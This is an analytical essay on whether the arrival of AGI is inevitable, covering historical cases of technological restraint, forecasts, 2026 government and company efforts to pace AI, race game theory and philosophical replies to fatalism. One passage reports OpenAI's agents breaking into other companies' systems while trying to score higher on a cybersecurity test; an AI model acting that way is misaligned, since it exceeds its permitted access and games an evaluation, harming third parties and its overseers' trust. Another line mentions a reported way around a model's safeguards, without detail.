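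The warning has had some effect on institutions. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should be off limits. They found this hard to decide. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. But some of the tools for making larger mirror molecules would also make a mirror cell easier to build. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, noted that governments still hadn't agreed on a plan.

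The way this effort began supports an argument about nuclear weapons that Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, made in 2019. He said that small communities of experts can prepare the ground for arms control before governments take it up. But mirror life is an unusually easy case. A mirror bacterium would threaten its maker as much as anyone else, so a country gives up very little power by refusing to build one.

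### Encryption and the pattern across cases

Encryption was close to the opposite. Strong encryption scrambles a message so well that even a government can't read it without the key. Until the 1990s American law treated it as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 a programmer released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. Officials investigated him for three years but never charged him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the source code as a book, and people abroad scanned it back into computers.

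In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials hold a copy of each key. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it. Online shops and banks needed secure connections, foreign firms could supply them, and American companies complained that export rules on encryption were losing them sales. The government relaxed most of those rules in January 2000.

| Technology | Advantage | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Outcome | Duration |
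|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | Large in war, small in peace | Swords and bows | Fairly easy to watch gunsmiths | Guns stayed, improvement slowed | About 1600s to 1850s |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection | Fairly easy | Nine states have them, most abstain | Treaty since 1970 |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hard | Ban holds in public, large secret breach | Since 1975 |
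| Human cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment | Hard before birth | No confirmed case | Since 1997 |
| Embryo editing | Small so far, perhaps larger over generations | Embryo screening | Hard before birth | Three known children | Bans in some countries since the 1990s |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | Few | Very hard | Controls collapsed | Most of the 1990s |
| Mirror bacteria | Small, with great danger to the maker | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Uncertain | Not yet possible | Since 2024 |

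The size of the advantage seems to matter most, as Dafoe would expect. It can't be the only factor, because nuclear weapons offer far more power than encryption software but have spread far less. A bomb requires rare materials and large plants, while one person can copy a program in seconds. Seven cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since encryption offered a large advantage, had few substitutes and was hard to detect, all at once.

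People can also change some of the conditions in the table. American security guarantees gave dozens of countries a substitute for nuclear weapons, and inspections made cheating easier to detect. A society's chance of refusing a technology therefore depends partly on what it and its rivals do beforehand.

### Do bans on decisive technologies always fail?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, accept that people can restrict some technologies. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams could replace it. But they argue that a ban can at most delay a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" that nothing else can provide. They think this includes advanced AI, because it could raise productivity in almost every field.

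They support the rule with nuclear weapons, encryption and two older cases. Catholic monarchies tried to control printing through licences and censorship but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. They call human cloning a possible counterexample but argue that it would take many decades or even centuries to give a country a real advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against the rule.

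Their point about cloning is sound, and it applies to embryo editing too. Their examples of failure are weaker. Britain was using the machines itself and banned exports to stop other countries from doing the same. The American government had strong encryption of its own, and the Catholic kings wanted presses that printed what they approved of. All three were trying to keep a technology to themselves or control its use rather than refuse it. Nuclear weapons come closer to a case of refusal, but the main treaty came more than twenty years after the first bomb. None of the four is a case where all the societies able to build a technology agreed beforehand to do without it.

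Even taken at face value, four failures are not many. If bans on decisive technologies succeeded half the time, four out of four would still fail one time in sixteen.

Drago thinks this rule, like the founders' broader theory, is unfalsifiable. The rule's defenders can say that any technology people developed offered a decisive advantage, and that any they left alone did not. He also notes that the claim has narrowed from technologies in general to decisive ones.

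Drago's own counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and anyone applying the rule might have concluded that societies would keep burning them. But people who worried about the climate saw that solar and wind power could become competitive. Governments subsidised them while they were still expensive, and they are now often the cheapest way to generate electricity. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up a safer technology so that it arrives before a more dangerous one or replaces it.

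He somewhat overstates the result when he says that renewables provide close to half of all electricity. They make up nearly half of the world's generating capacity, but they produced only about a third of its electricity in 2025. The example also doesn't contradict the rule. Nobody gave up fossil fuels while they were irreplaceable, and the world still burns a great deal of them. People created a substitute for coal, so the rule no longer covers it. But the example does undermine the broader claim that the course of technology is already fixed, because whether a technology is irreplaceable can depend on what governments chose to fund twenty years earlier.

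The choice of cases is a problem for both sides. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas argued that people underestimate how common technological restraint is, partly because weapons that armies considered and abandoned are less well known than those they built, such as the atomic bomb. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued similarly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) and listed valuable technologies that societies had held back. One was a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American rules blocked work on such vaccines from the 1970s until 2006. Her list shows that societies can hold back a technology even when it is profitable and obviously useful. But most of her examples don't test the narrower claim that societies can't refuse a technology that brings power, because a country doesn't risk conquest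 by going without something like a vaccine.

Barnett and colleagues could make their rule testable by saying in advance which technologies it covers. Experts could estimate how large an advantage each technology would give adopters over refusers, using only a description of it from when it first became feasible and without being told what happened next. "Quick and overwhelming" might mean that an adopter would become twice as rich or strong as a refuser within ten years, which requires an advantage of about 7% a year. The list would have to include feasible technologies that nobody built, as well as the famous ones.

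The test also needs a definition of failure. For example, a ban agreed to by every country able to build the technology might count as a failure if any major state or company used the technology within twenty years of its becoming feasible. Under the rule, such bans always fail, so a single clear success would refute it. Very few past technologies would qualify. Cloning and mirror bacteria offer too little advantage, and no such ban covered nuclear weapons before they existed.

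These cases better fit a weaker rule, which would also be easier to check: restraint is harder to keep up when the advantage is larger and comes faster, unless rivals can monitor one another or find a substitute. A forecast about AGI would then need evidence about how many developers could build it, what they could use instead and how easily others could detect their work.

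## Is the arrival of AGI inevitable?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Yet in November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). The delay is consistent with his earlier statements if he thinks people can change when AGI arrives but not whether it does.

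People who call AGI inevitable may mean any of three things:

- AGI will come eventually.
- AGI will come soon, say within ten years.
- AGI will come as a full substitute for human workers, and not only as a tool that helps them.

A ban that held for thirty years would refute the claim that AGI is coming soon, but AGI could still come eventually. And a few laboratories could have AGI while laws, costs or customers' tastes kept people in many jobs.

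### Four premises

The best argument for inevitability combines Dafoe's account of competition with some facts about AI:

1. AGI is feasible.
2. It would give whoever had it a very large advantage.
3. Several companies or countries could build it.
4. They can't make an enforceable agreement not to.

If all four are true, several actors have the means and a strong motive to build AGI, and nothing reliably holds all of them back. Somebody will therefore build it, unless a catastrophe intervenes. The argument applies even if nobody wants to live in a world with AGI, because each builder may only want to avoid living in one where a rival has it.

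The argument shows that AGI is inevitable, rather than just likely, only if each premise is close to certain. If four independent premises each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. These premises aren't independent, since a larger advantage also makes an agreement harder to enforce, but each still has to be close to certain.

### Does physics make AGI inevitable?

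Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, holds that AGI is inevitable. Garrison Lovely writes in his newsletter Obsolete that its followers derive this claim from the second law of thermodynamics, and that technology takes on "a mystical quality" for them. Their manifesto describes an engine of "technocapital" that "cannot be stopped".

The second law of thermodynamics holds that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy and matter are spread out. Accelerationists add an idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who argued that matter with a steady supply of outside energy can, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. Living things do this. Accelerationists extend the idea to civilisations, and then to AI, which they expect to use far more energy than people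 do.

The second law of thermodynamics is compatible with a future in which people build AGI and with one in which they ban it, because entropy increases in both. The law rules out perpetual motion machines, but it doesn't determine which of the futures it allows will happen.

A tendency towards faster energy dissipation wouldn't favour AGI in particular either. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and turns nearly all of it into heat, with or without people. People use about 20 terawatts, or one part in 6,000. Most of the sunlight that a solar-powered data centre turns into heat would have become heat anyway if it had fallen on bare ground, and a steelworks dissipates energy just as effectively as a data centre.

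Even when thermodynamics favours a change, it doesn't determine when that change will happen. At room temperature and normal pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, so the second law favours diamonds turning into graphite. They don't noticeably do so, because the atoms would first have to get over a large energy barrier. People can also put up barriers to technology, whatever pushes it forward, and physics doesn't show that those barriers will fail.

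The word "technocapital" suggests a better argument, that investors and competitors will keep AI development going. But this economic argument depends on the four premises.

### What forecasts of AGI assume

Human brains do general intellectual work on about 20 watts, so no law of nature prevents a physical system from doing it. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have denied that a machine could have real intelligence. Fisher and Severini treat this as one of three questions that divide believers in AGI from sceptics and that science can't settle. The question matters less for the argument about competition, because a country whose machines design better weapons has an advantage whether or not the machines understand what they are doing.

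Recent progress supports the view that AGI is feasible. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still fall short of good engineers in some ways. The best model in Anthropic's November comparison scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code.

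Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", which can do roughly what a typical person can. Digg reported in November that Legg gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even on his forecast, Minimal AGI is likely by then but not inevitable.

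Fisher and Severini's other two questions are how far back a forecaster should look for trends and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. Such forecasts can go badly wrong. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later predicted that the rate of technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. The forecaster Theodore Modis prefers S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off, and in 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would settle at around 72%. In the United States it is about 92% and still rising.

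Surveys of experts can overrepresent people who expect AGI. Nick Bostrom relied on such surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents in one set came from conferences that the pollsters ran. People who attend a conference on AGI are more likely than others to think AGI is coming.

In Fisher and Severini's account, progress speeds up when innovations come faster than new bottlenecks and stagnates when bottlenecks come faster. They cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, research effort would then have to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year.

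Companies can't train people much faster than that for long, but they can add AI researchers much faster if AI becomes good enough at research. There is some evidence that this has begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after only their initial training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it calculated that their errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This shows that progress has sped up recently, but not that AI will keep overcoming new bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

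Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon has to defend continued exponential progress. This is right for someone who expects AGI soon, but someone who expects it at some point doesn't need to defend exponential progress. Steady or even slow progress would eventually reach AGI unless it stalled first.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument against forecasts of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that new knowledge strongly affects the course of history, but that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history.

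How much this matters for AGI depends on whether AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet. If bigger and better-trained versions of current systems are enough, forecasting AGI is more like forecasting when builders will finish a bridge. If an idea is missing, nobody knows how long it will take to find.

People can sometimes predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it is. For decades, chip engineers correctly forecast how many transistors would fit on a chip before they had invented the methods needed to fit them. But Popper argued that a trend, unlike a law, continues only while certain conditions hold, and he warned that even a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade.

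Popper's argument counts equally against people who are sure AGI won't come, and it gives no reason to think AGI unlikely. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### Must AGI replace human workers?

The founders of Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues, argue that any country that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind, because machines could in principle do any task. Their argument compares having AI with having none, but a country that gave up AGI could still use specialised systems to design drugs or predict the shapes of proteins. The second premise depends on how much advantage AGI would give over the best AI short of it, which nobody has measured.

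Barnett and colleagues also argue that AI will replace workers rather than help them. They compare giving a human cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, with building a robot that cleans without a human. A cleaner with tools still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

Even a small need for human attention limits how much work each person can handle. If each room takes six minutes of a person's time, that person can handle at most ten rooms an hour, however many robots help. A firm that no longer needs those six minutes has no such limit. Barnett and colleagues think this applies to virtually every job, and that firms that keep human workers will therefore lose to fully automated ones.

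Drago, whose own company builds AI to help workers, has three replies:

- **Talent:** few people can advance the most capable AI, and Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. If such people chose to build tools for workers, the technology would develop differently.
- **Demand:** people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive.
- **Learning:** products for millions of individual customers can improve faster than products for a smaller number of large firms, much as solar panels became cheap through mass production.

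He proposes AI that is loyal to a single user and trained on that person's knowledge, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful systems for narrow fields.

Part of his case is out of date. When he wrote in 2025, he could say that AI agents were still stumbling and that tools for workers were more useful, but agents have improved a lot since then. He recognises that his argument about demand also holds only for a time, because people who have already lost their jobs can't spend much on tools. None of his replies removes the limit of six minutes a room, so people will keep a job in open competition only while their contribution outweighs the delay they cause.

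Not every job faces strong competition, though. Parents may want a human to look after their children, and Barnett himself has suggested that people might keep working in childcare. A country can require human judges without losing much trade or military power. So AGI may well replace people in most work that faces strong competition, but the claim that it must replace them everywhere is the weakest of the three, because it requires the four premises and also the consent of many customers, voters and regulators.

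Jan Kulveit, a researcher who has written about gradual disempowerment, objects to the determinism itself. He grants that humanity isn't well coordinated now, but he thinks it could become better able to act deliberately and could then choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. He also notes that in 2023 Barnett himself described a future in which people hand over power to AI, and thought it less than 50% likely, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the problem and plan around it. The 2025 essay doesn't mention this possibility.

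Kulveit shows that Barnett and colleagues assume the future will be as uncoordinated as the past, but he doesn't show that coordination will improve in time.

### Who could build AGI?

In a Carnegie Council interview, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum rejects the idea that AI is like the weather, which people can forecast but not change. She says a very small group of people chooses how to build AI and could choose not to build it. She is right about the group as a whole, but each company controls only its own choices and has little power over its rivals' choices.

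The group is small for now. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. If the American companies stopped, Chinese companies might catch up within months. But they could reach AGI more than a few months later than the Americans would have, because they would have to find new methods themselves instead of copying ones that already work.

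The need for advanced chips further limits the number of builders. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train advanced AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A few governments could together restrict almost everyone's access to these chips.

Restricting chips would work better for delaying AGI than for preventing it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued for five years, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400. Governments would then have to watch more and more buyers, and China is also trying to make its own advanced chips. But some of the efficiency gains come from large experiments, so restricting chips would probably slow those gains too.

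### What governments and companies have done

In June 2026 the US government showed it could take an AI model off the market within hours. *AI #173* recounts that the order reached Anthropic at 5:23 on a Friday afternoon. The government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Two days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing of advanced models.

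The models became available again on 1 July, after nineteen days. The order kept customers from using models Anthropic had already built, so it shows that the government can delay the release of AI, but not that it could stop a company, let alone other countries, from developing AGI.

Companies can also pause their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Altman, who had said in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible, now said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools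 to slow AI down if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting", so his plan is meant to delay and shape AGI, not prevent it.

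Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Agreeing on the speed of development is harder because American law restricts agreements between competitors. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

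The White House accord of 29 September affects how AI companies work but does not limit what they build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

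Anthropic went a little further in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. If six generations of models separated Anthropic from AGI, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days at most.

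Three major proposals before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away.

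Only one of these efforts, a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, aims to stop anything. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, but the statement gives nobody the power to enforce a ban. The proposed ban would also allow AGI that falls short of superintelligence.

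### Could rivals agree to hold back?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Whether that is right depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If either races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 10.

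| Your choice | If your rival holds back | If your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 − 10*p* |
| Race | 4 − 10*p* | 2 − 10*p* |

If the chance of disaster is 5%, racing is better whether the rival holds back (3.5 against 3) or races (1.5 against −0.5). If it is 20%, holding back is better as long as the rival also holds back (3 against 2), but racing is still better if the rival races (0 against −2). So when both sides think the danger is large, each will keep an agreement without being forced to, as long as it is confident that the other side is keeping it.

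The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on verification. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

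Software is easy to hide, but the large data centres that train the most advanced models need a lot of power and many chips, and inspectors could count the chips. The United States and China could also agree to each destroy a large share of their AI chips, which would be easier to check than a promise about how they use them. No agreement of either kind exists. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

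An agreement would also have to last. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of surviving fifty years and a 13% chance of surviving a century. Because restraint has to fail only once, it is easier to argue that AGI will come eventually than that it will come soon. But the yearly risk could fall as inspectors gained experience and countries came to rely on the agreement. If the risk started at 2% and halved every ten years, the agreement would have about a two in three chance of lasting indefinitely.

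## If AGI seems inevitable, does it matter what anyone does?

Suppose that no agreement between rivals will last, and somebody is going to build AGI. Many people would conclude that regulating it, protesting against it or refusing to work on it is pointless. Greek philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything.

### Why the idle argument fails

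Cicero, in *de Fato* (44 BCE), explains the argument with the example of an illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't in either case. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate", from the premise that the sentence "You will recover" has always been either true or false.

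Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BCE, believed that fate governs everything, but he denied that this makes action pointless. He accepted that some outcomes are fated whatever anyone does, such as the day of Socrates' death. But he thought others are fated only together with the acts that produce them. Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, and the wrestler Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, a sick person may be fated to call the doctor and so recover.

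AGI can't arrive unless someone builds it, just as Oedipus couldn't be born unless his parents conceived him. If AGI is fated, then so are the chip orders and the engineers' late nights that lead to it. The idle argument, that effort is pointless if the outcome is fated, also applies to the people building AGI as much as to those protesting it. An engineer who accepted it could stop working, because AGI would come anyway, yet few of the people who call AGI inevitable have stopped working on it.

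Londoners revived the argument when German aircraft bombed the city in the Second World War. They said that a bomb either had your number on it or it didn't. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, goes through their reasoning step by step:

1. Either a bomb will kill you tonight or it won't.
2. If it will, it will kill you whatever precautions you take.
3. If it won't, you will survive even if you take no precautions.
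4. So any precautions you take will be useless in the first case and unnecessary in the second.
5. So there is no point in going to the shelter.

Step 3 doesn't justify the word "unnecessary" in step 4. Logicians often use "if" in a weak sense, in which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose you are going to take shelter and survive. Then "if you take no precautions, you will survive" is true in the weak sense, because you will take precautions. But "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" is true for the same reason. Step 3 can therefore be true even if the shelter saves your life.

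A fatalist might answer that "if" normally has a stronger meaning, and that step 3 is about what would have happened if you had stayed in bed. But then step 3 no longer follows from the fact that you will survive. If a bomb destroys your bedroom while you are in the shelter, you will survive, even though you would have died if you had stayed in bed.

Dummett accepts the other half of the argument, that if you are going to be killed, any precautions you take will fail. This is true of the precautions you actually take, but not of those you neglect to take. Philosophy, et cetera (2005) gives the example of a skydiver who is going to die because he won't open his parachute. He would survive if he opened it, so it is false that he will die no matter what he does.

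Logicians still disagree about how best to describe the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Chrysippus's reply but says it is unclear exactly where the versions without the word "fated" go wrong. To refute one version, Bledin's *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals* develops a formal account of sentences with words like "whatever".

The argument fails even if determinism is true. Suppose a perfect calculator could have worked out in 1900 that you would survive tonight's air raid. To get the right answer, it would have to include your walk to the shelter. Similarly, a house would be cold without its thermostat, even though physics determines everything the thermostat does.

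Cicero also reports a different argument, by the philosopher Carneades, who said that if earlier causes produce everything, nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, he argued, so not everything happens by fate. This is the problem of free will, which Chrysippus's reply doesn't solve. The APA blog's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) points out that a fatalist can agree that precautions save lives and add that people were fated to take them. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the idle argument as a real problem for the Stoics. Whether people are free to choose is a separate question from whether their actions make a difference, since the shelter protects even people who had no choice about going there.

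### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer at an AI company may accept all this and still say that refusing to build AGI would achieve nothing, because somebody else would build it. Unlike the idle argument, this excuse can have a true premise, since whether AGI is built may depend on thousands of people but hardly at all on any one of them.

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, defended arms exports by saying that if Britain stopped selling, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes him and argues that this excuse fails even for people who judge actions only by their consequences.

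The excuse combines a factual claim, that refusing would change nothing, with a moral claim, that taking part is therefore acceptable. The factual claim is nearly true of most individual engineers. If 1,000 equally good engineers would take three years to build AGI, and their speed depended only on their number, losing one would delay it by about a day. If the company replaced her, the delay would be even shorter.

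But replacing someone affects more than one job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple method of comparing a worker with her replacement, because the replacement leaves a job that somebody else then has to fill. Suppose four people in a field do work worth 10, 9, 8 and 7, and an outsider could do work worth 6. If the best of them leaves, the others each move up one place and the outsider takes the last job, so the work done in each job is worth 1 less. The field loses 4 in total, but the simple method counts only the 1 lost in her old job. However, the project she refused to work on loses only that 1, and some of the other 3 may come out of work she wanted to support, such as safety research.

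A company can make a much larger difference. If the leading company stopped, AGI would be delayed by its lead over the next company, plus the time its rivals lost because they had nobody to copy, minus the time they gained by hiring its staff and buying its chips. If the lead were six months, the loss three and the gain two, AGI would arrive seven months later. It would also come from a different company, with different safeguards.

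The excuse that someone else would build AGI anyway also assumes that nothing could affect the other builders' plans. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and sped up their own work. An extra AI company can make its rivals hurry, just as an extra arms seller can lower prices and lead a violent regime to buy more weapons. Several companies can each be right that someone else would build AGI if they alone stopped, even if nobody would build it if they all stopped.

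The British philosopher Jonathan Glover illustrated the moral claim with a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that somebody else would take if one person refused it. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he defended the view that only the consequences matter, which would allow someone to take the job if refusing changed nothing. But he also warned against ignoring small differences. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. If each bowl holds a hundred beans, no villager would notice the loss of any single bean, but together the thefts leave every villager hungry.

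The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that consequences alone don't settle whether someone should do what another person would do anyway. In his example, a chemist called George is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes them but knows that a keener rival will take the job if he refuses. Williams argued that it matters to George that he would be the one making the weapons. Similarly, a hired killer can't escape conviction by proving that another gunman was ready to commit the murder.

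Anthropic has given a more ambitious reason for building advanced AI. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. This argument depends on the company making a positive difference rather than none, so it requires evidence that Anthropic's influence on safety outweighs any effect it has in speeding up the race.

In his 1953 lecture "Historical Inevitability", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin criticised historians who explain events by vast impersonal forces such as class, nation or progress. He thought such explanations take responsibility away from the people who acted. He didn't try to prove determinism false, but he argued that anyone who really believed it would have to give up much of our ordinary praise and blame. The historian E. H. Carr replied in 1961 that human actions are both free and determined, depending on the point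 of view, and that historians should still look for causes.

Carr's reply weakens Berlin's general claim about determinism, but it doesn't make the builder's excuse valid. Competition may explain why an executive decided to build AGI, but the executive still made the decision.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a 1985 article in which he recalled thinking that the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He was wrong about Germany, which by 1942 had given up any serious attempt to build a bomb during the war.

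Rotblat says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he doubted from the beginning whether his presence on the Manhattan Project was justified, but could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to an atomic bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb project long before, he resigned and returned to England. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

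Rotblat's departure doesn't seem to have delayed the bomb, which the United States tested in July 1945. A colleague who had told him that others would finish the work would have been right. But he had joined to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb, and that reason no longer existed. His refusal to continue also had effects outside the project. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

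His experience suggests a test for companies that say they must build AGI before a rival does. They should keep checking what the rival is really doing and say in advance what they would do if it stopped.

### When belief in a race starts one

Whether a rival stops developing AGI can depend on what each side expects of the other. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

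A simple game shows how this could happen with AGI. You and a rival each choose whether to wait or race, and the table gives your payoff.

| Your choice | If your rival waits | If your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If you think your rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting gives you 4*p* on average and racing gives you 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Waiting is better only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* has to be more than two-thirds.

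Suppose both rivals start 70% confident that the other will wait. Both wait, and each gets 4. Then a respected expert announces that the race is inevitable, and their confidence drops to 60%. Both now race and get 2, although their preferences haven't changed. Each sees the other racing, which seems to prove the expert right.

More rivals make trust harder to sustain. If even one rival racing would remove the benefit of waiting, then waiting makes sense only when you are more than two-thirds confident that all of your rivals will wait. A single rival who is 90% likely to wait meets that threshold, but if you have four such rivals who decide independently, the chance that all of them wait is only about 66%, so racing is the better choice.

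But if the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, belief doesn't matter, because racing is better whether the rival waits (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Neither talk of inevitability nor reassurance would change the decision to race. People who blame the race on such talk therefore have to show that the real payoffs are closer to those in the first game.

In the chip industry, a forecast helped to fulfil itself. From the 1990s, American chipmakers published a shared road map of the improvements they expected, and suppliers of lenses, chemicals and machines used it to plan what to have ready and when. This coordinated firms that could each have delayed the others, though the improvements still had to be physically possible.

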